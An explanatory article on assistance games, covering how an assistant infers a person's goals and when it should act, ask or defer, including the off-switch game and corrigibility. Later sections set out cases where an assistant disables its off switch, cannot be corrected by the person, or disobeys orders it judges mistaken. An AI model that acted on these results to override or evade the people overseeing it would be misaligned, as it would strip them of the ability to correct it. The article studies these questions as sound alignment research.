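# When an assistant that knows a person's objective should take over a shared task and when it should defer

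## The question and the model behind it

In artificial intelligence research, assistance is the problem of helping someone with a task when that person alone decides what counts as a good outcome. The assistant may be a household robot, a program on a desktop computer or an AI agent with access to someone's accounts. At each moment it can take over, doing part of the task without waiting for the person's decision, or it can defer, leaving the decision or the action to her. Most of the theory concerns an assistant that does not yet know what she wants. Researchers have given less attention to what it should do once it knows, perhaps because the answer looks obvious.

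A kitchen robot sees a person take out tomatoes and infers that she is making tomato soup. It has the recipe and could finish the soup alone before she is done chopping, but there are several reasons why it might not be right to do so. She may be cooking because she likes to cook, or because she is showing a child how. She may be about to add the tomatoes herself, so that the soup gets them twice. The robot may have misread her, and the tomatoes may be for a salad. Or she may never have agreed to let a machine use the stove, however much she wants soup. Only the misreading concerns what she wants to eat, so the other reasons could apply even if the robot knew she wanted soup.

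### Rewards, policies and beliefs

*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains from the basics the mathematics of sequential decisions, which provides the terms for stating such points exactly. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of a state of the world and an action, with higher numbers where the person is better off. In these models, the reward function is the person's objective. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over time, even if it gives up some reward now. When part of the state is hidden, the decision-maker keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities over what the hidden part might be, and revises it after every observation.

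Planning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. An assistant could use this method to infer a person's reward function and then act on it, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in this design. First, a robot that watches someone reach for coffee every morning, and adopts the reward function it infers, will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by making the person's reward the robot's fixed objective. The second flaw is more serious. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person goes about her task efficiently, as if nobody needed to learn from her, but people with a new helper explain and demonstrate. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell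 and colleagues modelled the interaction as a two-player game.

### The assistance game

They called the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though it is now commonly called an "assistance game". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a kitchen in which a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and cannot simply tell the assistant which. The sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and the soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes.

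| Part of the game | What it stands for | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| States, *s* | The situations the world can be in | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| Two sets of actions: *p* for the person, *a* for the assistant | What each party can do; the sets may differ | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| Transitions, *T* | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The amounts rise by whatever the two prepared |
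| Hidden parameter, *θ*, from a set *Θ* | What the person wants; only she observes it | Soup or sandwich |
| Reward, *R*(*s*, *p*, *a*; *θ*) | A single number that both parties receive | 1 for the dish she wants, 0 otherwise |
| Prior, *P*₀ | The probabilities of starting states and objectives, known to both parties | An empty counter and, say, even odds on the two dishes |
| Discount factor, *γ*, from 0 to 1 | How much a later reward counts against an earlier one | Below 1, an early dinner is worth more than a late one |

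The task begins with a starting state and a value of *θ* drawn from the prior. The person sees both, but the assistant sees only the state. At each step, each party chooses an action, both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. The world then moves to its next state, while *θ* stays fixed. An optimal solution is a pair of policies, one for each party, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because both parties share a reward function, the person benefits when the assistant learns what she wants. Good solutions therefore include teaching and learning, even though neither is explicitly part of the objective.

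The reward is a function of both *p* and *a*, so it can depend on who acts. Suppose a soup needs only the last tomatoes and is worth 10 points when finished (the numbers are invented). One person enjoys the work. If she adds the tomatoes herself, she gains 2 points for pleasure and loses 1 for effort, for a total of 11, against 10 if the assistant adds them. Another person is tired and takes no pleasure in the work. She loses 3 points for effort if she adds them herself, which leaves her with 7, against 10 if the assistant does it. Both want the same soup, but an assistant that knew the whole reward function would defer to the first person and take over from the second.

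The definition of an assistance game allows the reward to depend on who performs an action, but published examples seldom use this freedom. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game about office supplies, the reward counts paperclips and staples, weighted by the person's taste, regardless of who makes them. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to help build houses in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point and doing so incorrectly loses 1, whether the player or the assistant does it. The paper also counts a drop in the player's own actions as an improvement. With a simulated player, the assistant reduced those actions from about 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from 71 to 80 per cent. That is a good result for a player who wants a finished house, but a player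 who wants to do the building has lost some of it, and the reward function has no term for that loss.

### One planner for both parties

In cooperative games in general, finding the best pair of policies is much harder than finding one good policy, because each party has to allow for what the other knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game is easier, since the only private information in it is the person's knowledge of *θ*. The game can be handed to an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both parties see, but never *θ*. At each step the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". This makes the game a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a decision problem for a single planner with a partly hidden state. The size of its hidden state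 space is the number of world states times the number of possible objectives.

At least one optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about *θ*. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it summarizes the history without losing anything needed for the choice. The assistant can forget the order in which the person opened the cupboards, as long as it correctly updated its probabilities from what it saw.

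In the reduction, the coordinator's options grow exponentially with the number of dishes. With four actions and two dishes, the person has 4² = 16 possible rules, and the assistant's four actions bring the coordinator's options to 64 at each step. With ten dishes there are 4¹⁰ rules, about a million, and more than four million options. Malik and colleagues removed this growth. Because the person knows *θ*, a solver can compute her best reply to each of the assistant's plans directly and search over only the assistant's four actions. Their method also works for a person who makes mistakes, if the solver has a model of how her choices depend on the values of her options. In the original reduction, the assistant's policy is optimal only if she is perfectly rational.

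Now let the belief become certain. The person prepares tomatoes, a sandwich contains none, and if she never errs, the probability of soup is 1. The coordinator no longer needs rules with an "if" in them and can name an action for each party. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe this fully informed case as one planner over both sets of actions, a centralised "hive mind". It values each pair of actions by

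*Q*(*s*, *p*, *a*; *θ*) = *R*(*s*, *p*, *a*; *θ*) + *γ* · E[*V*(*s*′; *θ*)],

where *s*′ is the next state, E denotes the expected value and *V* is the most that the two can still earn from there. The planner takes the pair with the highest value. Asking has no place in this formula, because nothing about the objective remains to be learned. Yet the formula does not give all the work to the assistant either. After the first tomatoes the soup still lacks bread, meat and another unit of tomatoes. Two parties need two steps for that, one of them stands idle once, and several schedules are equally good. The planner picks any of them and fills in the person's half along with the assistant's.

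In practice, no planner assigns people their half of a joint policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both actors is "clearly infeasible in reality", and they describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned *θ*. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game of repeated single rounds in which the objective may change from round to round. They first let an imaginary "meta-player" choose both policies, then ask how two separate learners could come to match it. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee in the long run that even the meta-player earns more than about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint policy would earn. The joint planner is most useful as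 an upper bound. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use it this way, since no team can earn more than one whose members both already know the objective.

An actual assistant controls only *a*, and an older model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, starts from that fact. Fern and Tadepalli introduced it in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed it at length in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person has a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on her computer. The assistant sees her actions but not the goal, and the two take turns. Her policy is a fixed part of the environment and need not be optimal. The assistant's actions typically include doing nothing. If it knows the goal, it faces an ordinary planning problem over its own actions, in which it treats her likely next move as something that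 will happen anyway. Suppose that she adds the last tomatoes herself four times out of five and that a double portion spoils the soup. The assistant then does best to do nothing, even though it is certain that soup is her goal.

This is a best response, meaning the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the other party. It accounts for the person's habits, which the joint planner ignores, but not for her reasons to adapt to the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled her as a player in the game because a person who is treated as part of the environment has no incentive to teach. Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless returned to a fixed model of the human player to train their Minecraft assistant, because finding a best response to a fixed policy is again a problem for a single planner. The assistant's help is then only as good as the model of the person, and they spend much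 of their effort on finding a realistic one.

### What it can mean to know the objective

"The assistant knows what she wants" can mean that it knows the result she wants. Most of the examples use the phrase this way. In them, *θ* specifies soup, or a particular house, so an assistant that is certain about *θ* is certain what the result should be.

Knowing her objective can also mean knowing everything she cares about, including the effort, the mess, what she hopes to learn and who does the work. Only in this sense would certainty about her objective settle who should act, and an assistant that knows only the result she wants can't learn the rest by watching her for longer. If *Θ* contains only soup and sandwich, nothing she does can reveal that she would rather stir the pot herself. The assistant will see her reach for the spoon and take it as further evidence for soup. Hadfield-Menell proves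 a similar result for an assistant that receives orders and may depart from them. If its model of her preferences leaves out something she cares about, it keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely. He also shows that under general conditions, including diminishing returns and shared resources, optimising any fixed but incomplete version of her preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for her.

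An assistant may also believe it knows the person's objective when it does not. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a small example with toy blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the person and then the assistant will each add one. The shape she wants needs both new blocks at the side, while the other possible shape needs one at the side and one on top. The assistant interprets her move as if she were building alone. She puts her block at the side, which a lone builder would always do for the right shape and half the time for the wrong one. If the assistant began with a probability of 75 per cent on the wrong shape, her move raises the probability of the right shape from 25 to only 40 per cent, so the assistant puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put hers on top, the assistant would have put its own at the side, with the same result. Whenever the assistant begins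 with more than two-thirds on the wrong shape, no move of hers can stop it from completing that shape, so it is not corrigible (open to correction by the person) over that step.

The example is deliberately simple. She has one move and cannot take a block away or say "stop". In the richer environment used by Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant built some walls too high, the player broke a single block, and the assistant removed the rest. That player could object, and the assistant still had time to respond. In the block game, other ways of interpreting her move also free the assistant, but they belong to the question of how it works out what she wants. An assistant whose belief has reached exactly 1 is worse off, because it gives every alternative a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise that.

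All of this assumes that the person knows the objective from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops that assumption and simulates people choosing among options while they are still learning what each is worth. Help that accounted for this learning improved results for most of them. Help that treated their choices as noisy choices by someone who already knew the values could leave them worse off than no help.

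The assistance game specifies what the assistant can do, but not what the person has authorised it to do. A designer could add a penalty for unauthorised acts to the reward, but permission would then be one more preference to weigh against the others, and the assistant would act without it if the resulting soup were good enough. Fern and colleagues come closer to representing permission in a restricted version of their model, where the assistant offers a "helper action" and the person can carry on in her own way without penalty. This version assumes that an unhelpful offer never does harm, which is true of suggesting a folder but not of lighting a stove.

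### The decisions that follow

An assistant that shares a task with someone therefore has several decisions to make, and settling one of them does not settle those after it:

1. How sure is it of the objective, and on what evidence?
2. While it is unsure, should it act, ask or wait?
3. Once it is sure, does it still have a reason to let the person stop it?
4. Which part of the work does it do and which does she do, so that they do not both do the same thing?
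5. When both control the same device or movement, how much of the control stays with her?
6. Which tasks does she want to keep, even where the assistant would do them faster or better?
7. Which tasks should it hand back so that she keeps the skill, or the choice?
8. Which actions has she authorised, and who checks that the assistant keeps to them?

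## Working out what the person wants

An assistant watching someone cook sees only her actions, and most actions fit more than one dish. To infer her objective, it needs a list of possible objectives, each with a starting probability, and a model of how she would act under each one. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after each action.

For the model of the person, researchers mostly borrow a rule from psychology and econometrics. It treats her as noisily rational: she usually picks good actions, and the worse an action is, the less often she picks it. In the notation of the assistance game, the probability that she chooses action *p* is

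P(*p* | *s*; *θ*) = exp(*β* · *Q*(*s*, *p*; *θ*)) / Σ exp(*β* · *Q*(*s*, *p*′; *θ*)),

where *Q*(*s*, *p*; *θ*) is the total reward she can expect after *p* and the sum runs over all the actions open to her. The number *β* stands for how carefully she chooses. At 0 she picks at random, and as it grows she almost always picks the best action. Once the assistant has seen *p*, it multiplies its probability for each objective by the probability of *p* under that objective, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

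*b*′(*θ*) = P(*p* | *s*; *θ*) · *b*(*θ*) / Σ P(*p* | *s*; *θ*′) · *b*(*θ*′).

Suppose she can reach for tomatoes or bread (the numbers are invented). If she wants soup, tomatoes are worth 2 to her and bread 1. If she wants a sandwich, tomatoes are worth 0 and bread 2. With *β* = 1, she reaches for tomatoes 73 per cent of the time when she wants soup and 12 per cent when she wants a sandwich. An assistant that starts with even odds and sees her take tomatoes is now 86 per cent sure she wants soup. If it assumed she chose more carefully (*β* = 3), the same observation would make it 99.7 per cent sure, and if it assumed she chose at random (*β* = 0), it would stay at 50 per cent.

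### Acting as if alone is a poor way to teach

So far the person has chosen as though nobody were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use their office-supplies game to show that this is not her best policy. She first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant then works alone and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple 1 − *θ*, with every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Items from both rounds count.

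A person with *θ* = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips. In her own round, two paperclips earn 1.04 points and one of each earns 1, so two paperclips are best if she considers only that round. But an assistant that expects her to act as if alone will conclude from this choice only that *θ* is above 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant with nothing more to learn does best to act on the average of its belief, which here is 0.75. At that value, it expects 67.5 points from 90 paperclips and only 50 from 50 of each, so it makes 90 paperclips. They are worth 46.8 points to her, for a total of 47.84. If she had made one of each, the assistant would have inferred that she was indifferent and made 50 of each, for a total of 51. She would have lost 0.04 points in her own round and gained 3.2 in the assistant's.

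The same comparison works for any taste:

| She makes | The assistant then makes | Total for her |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 2*θ* + 90*θ* = 92*θ* |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − *θ*) |

Making one of each is better than making two paperclips when 51 is more than 92*θ*, which means *θ* is below 51/92, or about 0.554. It is better than making two staples when 51 is more than 92(1 − *θ*), which means *θ* is above 41/92, or about 0.446. A person whose *θ* is between these thresholds should make one of each, whereas a person acting as if alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. An assistant that knows she follows the new rule has no reason to change its replies, because the average *θ* is still 0.5 when she makes one of each and about 0.78 when she makes two paperclips. Neither party can gain by changing its policy alone.

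Teaching makes little difference in this game. Only about 11 per cent of the possible tastes lie between the thresholds, and teaching raises the average total from 69 points to about 69.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit when a simulated person steered a robot around a grid for half the available time and the robot then had to continue without her. When she acted as if alone, she drove straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. When she chose her route to teach the robot, she visited both rewarding areas. These instructive demonstrations did better on all three of the researchers' measures across 500 randomly drawn reward functions.

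### Telling actions and how to read them

If people choose their actions partly to show the assistant what they want, the assistant should take that into account when interpreting those actions. Researchers call such people pedagogic and such an assistant pragmatic, by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose these words and not others. A literal assistant interprets actions as if the person were working alone.

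Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built this into the noisy-choice formula by letting *Q* depend on the assistant's belief as well. The value of an action then includes what it will lead the assistant to do. This makes the calculation circular, because an action's value depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the action's value under each objective. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task and, at each step, look for choices and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

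In one kitchen task, soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Only the assistant can purée or toast. The person wants soup, but the assistant initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal assistant learns too little from this and never makes the soup. Given the same actions, a pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so she probably wants soup.

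When the assistant initially considered four recipes equally likely, the pragmatic pair cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time at *β* = 5. A literal assistant with a person who acts as if alone did so 46 per cent of the time. At *β* = 1, where the person chooses carelessly, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent, so informative actions help little if she often fails to take them. Malik and colleagues found the same behaviour in larger kitchens, where the simulated person sometimes chose an action that was worse for the meal because it was a better signal of what she wanted. In all these experiments, the person was simulated and behaved exactly as the assistant's model assumed.

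The person and the assistant can also have more than one workable convention. Fisac and colleagues describe a person with a red and a blue button who wants the assistant to fetch a red or a blue object. It is natural to press red for red, but pressing red for blue works equally well if both parties expect it, so solving the equations does not determine which convention to use. People tend to converge on whichever one stands out. An assistant that computes a different one will misread the person every time while being completely confident in its reading.

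### The inference ceiling

The block game from the previous section shows exactly what a literal assistant cannot learn. Call the shape with both new blocks at the side the "side shape", and the one with a block on top the "mixed shape". Let *b* be the assistant's starting probability for the side shape. A flawless lone builder starts at the side every time for the side shape and half the time for the mixed one, so when the assistant sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

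*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the assistant's probability cannot rise above it in one step, however rational the assistant assumes her to be. A starting probability of 10 per cent can rise only to 18 per cent. The assistant will add its own block at the side only if the updated probability exceeds one-half, which requires the starting probability *b* to be above one-third. So no move of hers can prevent the mixed shape when the assistant starts out more than two-thirds sure of it.

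More generally, suppose that *k* actions tie for best for a person acting alone with the true objective, that *m* tie for best under the only rival objective, and that she takes an action that is best under both. The ceiling is then *mb* / (*mb* + *k*(1 − *b*)). The more actions the rival objective would have left her to choose from, the more the assistant learns from her choice. If *k* and *m* are equal, it learns nothing.

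Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get past the ceiling by adding two layers of reasoning. They imagine a person who faces a literal assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. If she wants the mixed shape, she does better to place her first block on top, which leaves the assistant in no doubt. If she placed it at the side, the assistant might finish the side shape instead. If she wants the side shape, she has to start at the side to keep that shape possible. Each shape therefore has one best opening, so a pragmatic assistant that has followed this reasoning takes a first block at the side to mean that she wants the side shape, even if it had thought that shape very unlikely.

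The assistant can conclude this firmly only if the person is nearly perfectly rational. With a starting probability of 25 per cent and *β* = 1 for the imagined literal assistant, the paper's formulas give the side shape a probability of about 86 per cent if the person's own *β* is 5, but only 40 per cent, no better than the literal ceiling, if it is 1. When the starting probability is below one-third, making the imagined assistant more reliable shrinks the advantage of the telling move, and the rationality the method requires of the person grows exponentially.

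For one step to settle the objective and leave the pair with an optimal solution to the whole game, the actions that best communicate one objective must not also be the best for communicating another. Communicating must also lose no points, so that a team that already knew the objective could still earn the maximum after her move. The proof also relies on the limit in which both parties are perfectly rational. Where these conditions hold, computing time grows in proportion to the number of objectives times the number of actions on each side. The block game meets the first two conditions, but the office-supplies game does not. At *θ* = 0.52 the choice that communicates her objective loses 0.04 points, and three choices cannot distinguish a continuous range of tastes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation and did not test them with human builders.

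### If the person is not teaching

The main objection to pragmatic assistants is that people may not be teaching at all. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of an assistant that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is teaching would walk on it to show this, while a person who is not teaching would be equally likely to take either route. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal assistant becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden, which is also the ceiling in the block game. A pragmatic assistant becomes certain, and it is wrong if grass is allowed and the person just happened to take the pavement.

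Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. In any game where both parties receive the same payoff, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person, pragmatic assistant
2. pedagogic person, literal assistant
3. literal person, literal assistant
4. literal person, pragmatic assistant

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal one cannot help. Second, by the model's definition, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal person does. Third, the literal assistant is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot help.

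They then tested both assistants on demonstrations by 60 people recruited online, which Ho and colleagues had collected for an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points a tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people were paid only for their own points. In the other, they also received the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration, and they tended to visit several safe colours and loop back over them. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. But the pragmatic assistant also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not statistically significant.

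Part of the explanation is that people differ. The literal model fit 89.7 per cent of those who were only playing for themselves better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal one's hardly changed. At 90 per cent the pragmatic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways the researchers did not identify.

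Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that accuracy is not the only thing to compare. Whether or not its model is right, they argue, a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the person does. This gives her more control over the outcome and reduces the overconfidence of literal assistants. The block game lends support to both sides. Suppose that a quarter of people want the side shape, that the assistant knows this proportion, and that nobody makes mistakes. The shares of people who get the shape they want are then:

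| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 75% | 62.5% |
| Person picks telling actions | 75% | 100% |

This order matches the one Milli and Dragan proved, and a designer who expects people to act as if alone should choose the literal assistant. But the literal assistant fails only people who want the side shape, and they can't prevent this with their one move. The pragmatic assistant fails people who wanted the mixed shape and happened to open at the side. They could have avoided this by opening on top, if they knew how the assistant would interpret the move. So the case for pragmatic assistants depends on whether people can learn the convention.

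### Learning a convention over many rounds

A person who works with the same assistant every day might learn its conventions through practice. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, whose game of repeated rounds the previous section introduced, study when two separate learners can do this. In each of *T* rounds the person sees that round's objective and acts, the assistant sees her action and replies, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers measure success by "assistance regret":

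(1 − 1/e) · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the two actually earned).

The factor 1 − 1/e is the limit of about 63 per cent from the previous section. The paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the first efficient algorithms proven to make this regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Without prior agreement between the person and the assistant, regret grows roughly as *T* to the power of ¾. If they agree beforehand on a codebook, in which a string of the person's actions stands for a new policy for the assistant, it grows roughly as the square root of *T*. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 points a round without a codebook and 0.01 with one.

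The person plans a pair of policies from the objectives she has had so far, follows her half, and rarely changes the plan. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of her actions and learns which reply to that action has recently worked well. Because she rarely changes the plan, the assistant has time to catch up, and its quick adjustment limits the losses when she does change it. The assistant learns only how to respond to her actions, without needing a list of objectives or working out what she wants.

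This makes the guarantee less dependent on a model of her choices, but the assistant must see the reward after every round, so someone has to score every dinner. The person also has to follow her part of the algorithm, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues offer no evidence on whether people do. They also assume that the sequence of objectives is fixed before play begins, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person whose tastes change because of the help she receives. If objectives can change in response to what the two do, then in some games regret against the best fixed pair grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In one such game, with three objectives and only two signals, the learners average no more than one-half per round in the worst case, while the best fixed pair would have earned at least two-thirds.

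### When the assistant is surer than its evidence allows

An assistant's probability is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and one way to check whether it relies too heavily on them is to vary them. In the tomato example, confidence in soup rose from 86 to 99.7 per cent when only *β* changed. If an assistant is certain only when it assumes the person is very careful, its certainty did not come from watching her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran a related test in their grid world, varying how rational the robot expected the person to be. The robot lost the least reward at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour. When it expected perfection, many reward functions predicted the same route, so it could not use her demonstration to distinguish between them.

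An assistant can also check its confidence against the literal ceiling. If an action is equally good for two objectives, any confidence above the ceiling depends on assuming that the person chose the action to inform the assistant. The assistant may have grounds to assume this, for instance if she has just said that she is demonstrating. Otherwise, the experiment with 60 people is a reason to stay closer to the literal reading.

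A model that predicts her next action well may still be poor at inferring what she wants. Milli and Dragan construct a small example in which one model of a person makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another model does, yet is worse at recovering the objectives behind it. An exact estimate of how often soup-makers reach for tomatoes improves a model's predictions but not its inferences, because tomatoes already show that she is making soup. Its inferences depend on how it treats the bread, which could be the start of either dish.

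An inferred objective should also stay the same when the surroundings change. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) shows a person walking to the same corner of three different mazes. A standard Bayesian method infers different preferences from each walk because its estimate partly reflects the layout of the walls. Similarly, if an assistant has only watched a person in one kitchen, what it infers about her preferences may partly reflect that kitchen. Kleine Büning and colleagues let the assistant choose which doors to open, so that it can create new situations and test which explanations still fit the person's behaviour. In their simulations, this gave a much better estimate of the reward than watching in a fixed setting.

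An action that none of the candidate objectives explains is the hardest case to notice from the probabilities alone. Suppose the person takes out flour, and the assistant's model gives this a chance of 0.2 per cent if she wants soup and 0.01 per cent if she wants a sandwich. Bayes' rule compares the objectives only with each other, so from even odds the assistant becomes 95 per cent sure of soup. Yet its model gave flour only about a one in a thousand chance overall. She is probably baking a cake, which is not on the assistant's list. Bayes' rule discards this overall probability when it rescales, so a designer who wants the assistant to notice such surprises has to make it keep that number. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such actions out of their analysis of the block game, remarking that an assistant that saw them would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

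## Acting, asking or waiting while the objective is uncertain

An assistant has to decide whether its belief about what a person wants is good enough to act on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this decision to a single proposed action. The assistant can take the action, do nothing, or propose it and let the person decide. The action is worth *U* to her, which may be positive or negative, and doing nothing is worth 0. She knows *U*, but the assistant has only probabilities for its possible values.

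| The assistant | If she approves | If she says no |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | *U* | *U* |
| Waits for her decision | *U* | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the original story, the assistant is a robot with an off switch. The person can reject the robot's proposal by pressing the switch, and the robot can prevent this by disabling the switch. The same payoffs apply to any proposal that a person can reject.

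### The hotel booking

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrated it in a 2019 book with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through the example. The assistant believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to the person, with every value equally likely. If it books, the average result is 10. If it proposes the hotel and waits for her decision, and she always judges correctly, she approves 60 per cent of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average. She turns down the rest, which count as 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 · 30 = 18.

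The 8 points between booking and waiting are the bad bookings she prevents: 40 per cent of cases, at an average loss of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who never errs always makes waiting at least as good as the other two options, and strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could turn out either way. Compared with acting, waiting removes only the cases where *U* is negative. Compared with doing nothing, it adds only the cases where *U* is positive. Its advantage over the better of the two is the smaller of those amounts, so it depends heavily on what the assistant already believes:

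| Value of the booking, evenly spread | Act | Do nothing | Wait | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

Her decision is worth most to an assistant that is torn and very little to one that is nearly sure.

### Mistakes and the cost of asking

Suppose now that she misjudges the hotel with probability *e*, however good or bad it is. She turns down a share *e* of the good bookings and approves a share *e* of the bad ones, so waiting is worth

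0.6 · (1 − *e*) · 30 − 0.4 · *e* · 20 = 18 − 26*e*.

Booking outright becomes better than waiting when *e* passes 8/26, or about 31 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch.

A flat error rate is a harsh assumption, because people seldom approve a hotel they would hate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisy-choice rule from the previous section, under which mistakes cluster around the cases that hardly matter. With *β* = 0.1, she would misjudge the hotel about 14 per cent of the time, but waiting would still be worth about 16.5 points. The same number of mistakes spread evenly would bring it down to 14.4. For a bell-shaped belief with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show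 that the advantage of waiting is

*σ*² · E[slope] − |*μ*| · P(she overrules the assistant),

where the slope is how fast her probability of approving rises with *U*. The second term is what the assistant would lose if she overruled it at random, as a lightning strike on the switch might. The first term makes up for this when the assistant is unsure and her decisions respond to what is at stake. If they don't respond at all, the slope is zero and waiting can never beat the better of acting and doing nothing.

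So far her answer has been free. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the original result depends on this. If each question costs her *c* points in time and attention, waiting is worth 18 − 26*e* − *c*:

| Her error rate | *c* = 0 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
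| 20% | 12.8 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 8.2 | 5.2 |

Booking is worth 10 points, so the assistant should ask wherever the table shows a value above 10. If the judge never errs, the assistant should ask as long as the penalty for asking is below 8 points. If the judge errs a fifth of the time, the penalty must be below 2.8 points. The nearly sure assistant in the previous table should not ask if the penalty is more than half a point.

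Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulated population of customers to test the effect of making an assistant more doubtful than its evidence warrants, which a designer might do to encourage asking. The extra doubt strengthened the assistant's reason to wait but lowered the average value customers received. That value was highest when the assistant's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian calculation. The loss from extra doubt was steeper when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

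### Orders from a person who makes mistakes

In the hotel example the assistant commits to following her answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that hears an order and then decides whether to follow it. In each round the person faces a new situation and orders one of several actions. The actions differ in features such as price or noise, and her objective is a fixed set of weights on those features. She chooses her orders by the noisy-choice rule. A blindly obedient assistant does whatever she orders, while an inferring assistant estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best for the average of its belief about them.

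Milli and colleagues prove that the inferring assistant, if its model is right, never does worse on average in any round than one that always obeys. It can always follow the order, so it disobeys only when another action has a higher expected value given all her orders so far. The two assistants behave identically if she never errs. If she does err, the inferring assistant gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are best by her own weights. When she errs more often, the assistant eventually gains more but takes longer to learn her weights.

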